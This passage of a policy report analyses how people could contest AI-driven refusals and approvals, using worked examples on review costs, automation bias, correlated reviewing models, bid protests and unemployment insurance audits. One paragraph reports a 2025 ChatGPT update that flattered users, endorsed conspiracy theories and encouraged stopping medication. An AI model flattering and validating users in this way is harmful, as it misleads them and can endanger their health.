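The table compares these costs with the number of mistakes corrected. It assumes that 10,000 of the refusals are wrong and that AI help raises the share of wrongly refused people who contest from 10% to 60%. As in the earlier example, reviewers reverse 80% of the wrong refusals they see and 5% of the right ones.

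| | 1% contest | 20% contest |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| Challenges by wrongly refused people | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 800 | 4,800 |
| Right refusals mistakenly reversed | 50 | 1,700 |
| Hours of review | 4,000 | 80,000 |
| Hours per wrong refusal corrected | 5 | 17 |

The higher contest rate corrects six times as many mistakes but takes 20 times as much work. Each additional correction takes 19 hours of review, which would cost $950 at $50 an hour. That may be well worth paying to correct a mistaken refusal of medical care, but probably not to correct a mistaken refusal of a $200 grant.

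If the agency kept only its original two and a half staff, they would have six minutes for each of the 40,000 challenges. The agency could let a backlog build up instead, but then people with good cases would wait behind everyone else. Either way, it would be tempted to let AI do some of the reviewing.

### Sorting, recommending and deciding

The most limited use of AI is to sort challenges, sending each to the right team or putting the most promising first. Suppose the agency can review only 8,000 of the 40,000 challenges. If it picked them at random, about 1,200 would come from people who were wrongly refused. If AI sorting tripled the share of such cases, the number would rise to about 3,600.

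That would still leave 2,400 good cases unreviewed. Unusual cases are especially at risk, because a sorting model trained on past successes may not recognise a new kind of mistake. Harris warns that rigid systems could filter out complex cases or miss signs that someone is vulnerable. The agency could look for these failures by also reviewing a random sample of the challenges its model ranked lowest.

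AI can also summarise a case and recommend a result for a person to decide on, or make the decision itself, as Brazil's data protection law allows. The European Ombudsman is exploring AI for summarising long documents but won't let it make decisions, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman* (2026). Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service has also promised that people will continue to make its decisions.

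### Whether human reviewers catch the AI's mistakes

Keeping a human in charge helps only if that person notices bad recommendations. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. It describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, even experienced radiologists became significantly less accurate.

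An appeal, unlike a scan, gives the reviewer a reason to doubt the original decision, which could make the reviewer less likely to defer. But a reviewer with six minutes per case may not have time to consider that reason. A reviewer may also fear the consequences of overruling a system that later turns out to be right.

The EDPS also cites a tool that police in Durham, England, began using in 2017 to predict whether suspects would reoffend. Officers made the final decisions but often followed the tool's recommendation. The EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias, but agreement alone doesn't prove that, because officers should often agree with a tool that is usually right. A better test would measure how often they follow the tool when it is wrong.

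An agency could measure this by giving reviewers some cases with recommendations it knows are wrong. It could also have them record their own view before they see the AI's. The EDPS suggests showing how confident the system is, explaining its reasoning, and designing screens that encourage critical thinking. It also argues that if staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as though it were making the decisions by itself.

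### When the reviewing model shares the mistake

In 2025, two people without lawyers cited a nonexistent case, *Tucker v. United States*, in separate cases at the Court of Federal Claims. The court suggested that two AI programs might each have invented the name from the Tucker Act, which gives the court its jurisdiction. Or the two people may have used the same program. Either way, asking a similar model to check the citation might not have exposed the mistake.

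The same thing can happen when one model reviews another's decisions. If both were trained on a lender's past refusals, both may underrate applicants who are paid by the hour. The reviewing model would then confirm the refusals that most need correcting.

A simple accuracy test could hide this problem. Suppose an agency tests two reviewing models on 10,000 refusals, 500 of which are wrong. One model makes its mistakes independently of the deciding model and is right 90% of the time. The other is nearly a copy of the deciding model, so it repeats 80% of the deciding model's mistakes and seldom disagrees with its correct decisions.

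| | Independent model | Near copy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals reversed | 450 of 500 | 100 of 500 |
| Right refusals upheld | 8,550 of 9,500 | 9,405 of 9,500 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 95% |

The near copy has higher overall accuracy but catches less than a quarter as many wrong refusals. An agency that chose its reviewer by overall accuracy would pick the wrong model for finding mistakes. The near copy would also reverse only about 2% of the refusals, which the agency might cite as evidence that its original decisions were sound. But the independent model would wrongly reverse 950 correct refusals, so a person should probably check its proposed reversals.

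Adding a human reviewer may not catch much of what the near copy misses. Suppose a reviewer working alone would catch 80% of the 500 wrong refusals, or 400. Given the near copy's recommendations, the reviewer accepts the 100 correct reversals but examines only 30% of the 400 wrong refusals that the near copy missed, and catches 80% of those. That adds 96, for a total of 196, less than half of what the reviewer would have caught alone.

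A second model bought from another company may not be independent of the first. Two products can use the same underlying model, and models from different developers can learn from the same biased records. Even a different model will repeat a mistake if it is given the same wrong income figure or the same bad rule. Any model told to average incomes as Robodebt did would have confirmed the false debts.

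An independent review would therefore need to let the person correct the file and submit new evidence, and it would need to question the rules as well as how they were applied. The reviewing model should produce its decision before it is given the original one. Someone other than the organisation under review should test the model on decisions known to be wrong and decisions known to be correct, and report separately how many wrong ones it catches and how many correct ones it upholds. If the organisation could choose among several reviewers, it would have an incentive to pick the one that reversed the fewest of its decisions.

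## Which features of bid protests could be carried over to AI decisions?

Losing bidders are unusually well placed to challenge a decision because they know they lost, can often afford a lawyer, and may have millions of dollars at stake. Since they are challenging an award to somebody else, their protests can also expose an undeserved win. An applicant whose bank refuses a $1,000 loan has much less to gain and probably has no lawyer.

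Nobody seems to have tried protest-style procedures on AI decisions, so any answer about what would carry over is an inference from procurement and related systems, of which US unemployment insurance is probably the most useful.

### Who would challenge a wrong approval?

When an AI system wrongly favours someone, the mistake is most likely to come to light if another person loses out as a result and learns of it. The table sorts decisions by whether these conditions typically hold.

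| Decision | Who loses if the system wrongly favours someone? | Would they know? |
|---|---|---|
| Government contract | Other bidders | Yes |
| Research grant | Other applicants | Usually, if the funder publishes its awards |
| Job or university place | Other applicants | They know they lost, but rarely to whom |
| Unemployment benefit | The former employer, whose taxes may rise | Yes |
| Harmful post left online | The people it harms | Often |
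| Loan | The lender, if the borrower defaults | Eventually |
| Most other benefits | Taxpayers | No |

Grants are the closest match to contracts. Applicants often have institutions supporting them, they know the published criteria, and they can see who won. They may also share bidders' fear of offending an organisation whose money they will need again.

Job applicants have rivals, but little financial reason to challenge a rejection. Suppose a job is worth $20,000 more to a candidate than her next best option, and screening software wrongly rejects her. If a successful challenge would put her back on the list with a one-in-ten chance of the job, it is worth $2,000 to her, which wouldn't pay for much of a lawyer's time.

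A lender has no outsider watching its approvals, but it has less need of one because it loses money when it lends to the wrong people. It gets no similar signal when it wrongly refuses someone. Challenges are therefore most valuable in lending for catching wrongful refusals, which applicants already have a motive to report. A benefits agency may never learn about its wrongful approvals or its wrongful refusals.

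Some benefits do put applicants in competition with rivals they can't identify. One example from Pi and colleagues is Jordan's Takaful programme, which ranks households for cash assistance. Critics say it misclassifies poor families because it relies on indirect signs of wealth, such as utility spending. If the money runs out partway down the list, a family ranked too high takes another family's place. The family that misses out can't see its neighbours' data, so it has no way to object to their ranking.

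Other harms involve no decision that anyone could appeal. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained online that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking medication. The company withdrew the update about a week later. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* points out that this fault was easy to demonstrate and often funny, so complaints about it spread. A fault that affects a few people, or many people slightly, may never attract that attention. The FairFare project dealt with this problem by pooling pay data from rideshare drivers, who used the results to organise and influence legislation.

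### Challengers on both sides

Unemployment insurance suggests that the important feature is an informed opponent, who need not be a competitor. American employers generally pay more unemployment tax when their former workers claim benefits, so they have a reason to contest approvals. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Appeals Reversal Rates* accordingly separates employers' appeals from claimants'.

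In March 2026, according to the State of Oregon's *Benefit Appeals* (2026), claimants won 444 of the 1,469 first-level appeals they brought (30%), and employers won 65 of 178 (37%). The original decisions in those 65 cases had favoured the worker, who would not have appealed against them.

An opponent can also deter people who have good claims. A study summarised in WorkRise's *Employer practices* found that workers are less likely to claim benefits if their former employer often appeals. The researchers suggest that these workers expect to lose. Employers that appeal more often also pay less and lay off more people, so their former workers may differ in other ways. Still, deterrence is a plausible explanation.

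The side with more money may gain even when nobody appeals. *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges* (Hübert, 2019) models a judge who has no bias but strongly dislikes being overruled. Because the losing party decides whether to appeal, the judge starts to favour parties with more resources. An agency that tuned an AI system to reduce reversals could likewise end up favouring employers over workers who can't afford to appeal.

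### Notice, pauses and evidence

Good notice is the cheapest feature to copy, and the others depend on it. In the earlier example, only 20% of wrongly refused people contested, partly because just half of those who received a clear notice suspected a mistake. If notices gave better reasons and 75% suspected a mistake, 30% would contest, and an agency with 500 wrong refusals would correct 120 of them instead of 80.

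Software could produce some of these reasons automatically. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes a tool that queries a hiring system twice about each decision to estimate how many points a candidate lost because of information that stands in for a protected characteristic, such as race. A rejected candidate who received that estimate would have something specific to challenge.

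But notice is of little use if people can't then challenge the decision. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) cites a study that describes Canada's federal register of AI systems as offering "visibility without contestability". In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a member of a civil society organisation couldn't tell from a municipality's entry in an algorithm register how the municipality would handle complaints. An official said complaints went to the caseworker already responsible for the case.

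The automatic stay is harder to copy. It suits decisions that take away something a person already has, such as a benefit, because the agency can keep paying it. Pausing the refusal of a new loan achieves nothing, since the applicant still has no loan.

In hiring, a pause during a challenge could hold the job open, but almost every vacancy would be put on hold. If 200 people are turned down for a job and each has a 3.5% chance of contesting, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one will. A contract competition has far fewer losers, so a challenge is less likely. It would be more practical to pause before the decision. The hiring tool has a mode that holds back suspicious rejections until a person has looked at them, so it delays only those cases.

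Even for existing benefits, pausing a decision during an appeal costs the agency money. Suppose 1,000 people appeal against cuts of $500 a month, each appeal takes three months, and 30% succeed. The pause saves the winners from going without a total of $450,000 while they wait, but the agency pays $1.05 million to people who turn out not to qualify. Recovering that money would reduce the cost, but the risk of a large debt would discourage people who are unsure of winning from appealing.

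Access to the record would help most when the fault lies in how a system treats people compared with one another. Stewart describes a 2023 case against the tutoring company iTutorGroup, in which the US employment regulator compared results across applicants and showed that hiring software had systematically rejected older ones. In a bid protest, lawyers can compare the evaluations of rival bids under a protective order. Licensed representatives could do the same for job applicants, but somebody would have to pay them, and every disclosure would put the other applicants' privacy at risk.

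Access to evidence also can't make up for a missing legal right. Stewart's collection includes six cases against online platforms in which the challengers obtained full evidence about the algorithm. They lost all six because Section 230, a US law, shields platforms from many claims over what their users post. A losing bidder can usually point to a rule in the solicitation. A lender's applicants could do the same only if the law defined what counts as a wrong refusal.

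### Reviewers, rulings and refusals to comply

An independent reviewer has no reason to protect the original decision, but challengers won't necessarily win more often. California sends disputed refusals of medical treatment for injured workers to independent review. The reviewers overturned 12.7% of these refusals in 2024, up from 10.2% the year before, according to Insurance Journal's *Report Shows California Workers’ Comp Medical Review Denials Still Rarely Overturned* (2025). Medicare Advantage insurers, reviewing their own refusals, reversed 81% of those that patients appealed. The two systems are too different for a fair comparison. California's reviewers could be strict, or its insurers could be correcting the obvious mistakes before cases reach independent review.

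Outside review also costs too much for small decisions. An organisation could handle the first challenge itself and, if enough is at stake, automatically send the cases it rejects to an outside reviewer, as Medicare Advantage plans do. Abiri argues that the organisation shouldn't be able to control which cases the reviewer hears or to withhold records.

A short deadline works better for completing a review than for filing a challenge. Ten days is enough for a company whose lawyers expected a dispute, but not for someone who is ill or has just lost a job. Abiri proposes short, published timelines for the review, and says that silence from the organisation shouldn't count as a refusal. But without enough staff, a deadline could make the review worse.

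Published rulings mainly help later applicants, so the person who brings the case has little reason to care about them. Shavell (2010) notes that a reversal may make new law that doesn't matter to the appellant, so a person's motives for appealing can differ from society's interest in the appeal. This is a reason to publicly fund cases that raise a common problem, and to publish why a decision was corrected even when the case ends early.

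Publication would take some staff time, mainly to remove personal details, and could reveal how to cheat a fraud detector. Abiri suggests a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any rule changes that followed. Listing the rule changes is important because organisations can gain public trust by displaying an appeals procedure that changes almost nothing.

Reporting non-compliance takes little effort, and it seems to work well for GAO, whose recommendations agencies rarely refuse. But GAO reports to Congress, which controls agencies' budgets. A list of lenders that ignored a reviewer would have much less effect unless it went to a regulator that could fine them. For private companies, binding rulings are probably better.

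### Spending the same effort on random audits

An agency with time for 290 reviews could wait for challenges or pick cases at random. The table compares these options for the earlier example of a system that made 10,000 refusals, 500 of them wrong. In both columns, reviewers reverse 80% of the wrong refusals they see and 5% of the right ones.

| | 290 challenged refusals | 290 random refusals |
|---|---|---|
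| Wrong refusals among them | 100 | 14.5 |
| Wrong refusals reversed | 80 | about 12 |
| Right refusals mistakenly reversed | 9.5 | about 14 |
| Unbiased estimate of the error rate | No | Yes, after allowing for reviewers' mistakes |

Challenges correct nearly seven times as many errors as the random audit. If the agency reversed every decision the auditor disagreed with, it would create slightly more mistakes than it fixed, so a second person should check those decisions first.

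The audit is much better for measuring the system. Its reviewers would disagree with about 25 of the 290 refusals, or 8.75%. To find the true error rate *e*, the agency has to allow for their mistakes:

0.80*e* + 0.05(1 − *e*) = 0.0875

This gives *e* = 5%, the right answer. But with a sample of only 290, chance could easily move the estimate anywhere between about 1% and 9%. The agency would also need to know how often its reviewers err.

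Audits can cover approvals too. Suppose the same agency approves 30,000 applications, 900 of them wrongly. Challenges would probably reveal none of these mistakes, but an audit of 290 randomly chosen approvals should find about nine.

Such audits have found mistaken refusals in US unemployment insurance. O'Rourke (2025) explains in *Workers Denied* that each state must sample at least 150 refusals a year in each of three categories, based on past earnings, the reason for leaving a job, and continuing conditions such as looking for work. Investigators interview the people involved again and gather new evidence. In 2023, they found that between 11% and 13% of refusals in each category were wrong.

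O'Rourke's figures for earnings and continuing conditions imply about 588,000 wrong refusals nationally. States had resolved only about 66,000 of them, or 11%, by the time the investigations ended. Some of the other workers may have won appeals later, but 11% is not far from the 16% in the invented example. This system also has audits that don't depend on appeals, so we don't have to guess the number of errors from the number of appeals.

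The investigators also found faults that a protest would probably miss. About 97% of California's refusals based on earnings contained an error, although only 26% of the refusals were wrong. Most of the errors involved a required check of earnings from a different period, and that check usually wouldn't have changed the result. When an error wouldn't have changed the result, a protester would lose for lack of prejudice.

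States audit approvals in the same way. The U.S. Department of Labor's *UI Payment Integrity* reports that this sample covers about 24,000 cases a year, and the department's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) gives states instructions for completing both the paid and the refused samples for 2025.

Even a large national audit can include very few decisions of an important type. California's 2023 sample included only eight refusals over whether someone had looked for work. Investigators judged about 30% of them wrong, after weighting, but eight cases are too few to show whether there is a real problem. Finding an error also doesn't guarantee a remedy. Georgia couldn't take official action on more than a quarter of the wrong refusals, probably because its rules had made them final.

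### Letting challenges direct the audits

Challenges and audits would work better together. Suppose that 300 of the 500 wrong refusals happened because the software ignored income from second jobs, and that the agency refused 600 people with second jobs in total. If 20% of the wrongly refused people contest, reviewers will correct 80 of those 100 errors, including 48 caused by the ignored income. If the agency records the reason for each reversal, it should notice the pattern.

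The agency could then inspect 50 of the other refusals that involve a second job. About 22 would be wrong, compared with two or three in an ordinary random sample of 50. Once it had confirmed the fault, the agency could repair the software and reassess all 600 applicants. That would correct the remaining 252 errors of this kind, including errors affecting people who never complained. In total, the agency would correct 332 errors, or 66% of all errors, instead of 16%.

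Auditors should spend the time they don't use on complaints checking random refusals and approvals. If complaints alone decided where auditors looked, an organised group could draw attention away from more serious faults, and people who rarely complain would get no help. Random checks also matter because, in Hübert's model, appeals can lead judges to put less effort into deciding correctly. A company might similarly treat its customers' complaints as free quality control and release a system before it was ready.

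The reassessment would be harder for a model with no single faulty rule, because the agency might not know whose cases were affected. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns that cancelling every decision made by an unlawful AI system could overwhelm the agency and affect millions of people whom the fault didn't harm. In the second-job example, cancelling all 10,000 refusals would mean redoing 9,400 that the fault didn't affect. It may be better to leave the decisions in place while the agency reconsiders them, unless the system has systematically refused eligible people. Courts could also order outside audits.

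Several published proposals contain parts of this scheme:

- Abiri would have organisations periodically review recurring issues from appeals and explain how the appeals had changed their rules.
- *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* sets out a process in which people report problems with an AI system, an administrator analyses the reports together, and certain results trigger action.
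- *Collective Recourse for Generative Urban Visualizations* (2025) applies a similar idea to AI-generated pictures of cities. Once group complaints passed a threshold, the institution would have to make a change, test it on the affected groups and record the result publicly.
- Alfrink and colleagues describe running decisions through a second automated system outside the organisation and sending disagreements to a person. This could flag wrong approvals as well as wrong refusals, provided the two systems didn't share the same mistakes.

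Audits could also give challengers information. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, but *Between Niti and Nyaya* notes that the law leaves remedies to other mechanisms. The hiring tool described earlier can produce a ranked list of suspicious rejections along with the overall audit. If employers had to notify the people on that list, some who would not otherwise have suspected a problem could ask for a review.

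A company that runs the scheme itself can repair its system quickly but may ignore the reports. An outside body can apply pressure, though it usually knows little beyond what people tell it. GAO avoids much of this problem because it is independent and can see the agency's files. A regulator with similar access to AI systems would be a sensible choice to run a combined scheme.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* says that, as far as its researchers know, no such reporting system is in mainstream use for AI. The closest practical example may involve an algorithm used by DUO, the Dutch student grants agency. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that concerns about the algorithm's fairness led to external audits, for which DUO supplied data and documents. The auditors found that the algorithm had a discriminatory effect, and the affected students got redress.
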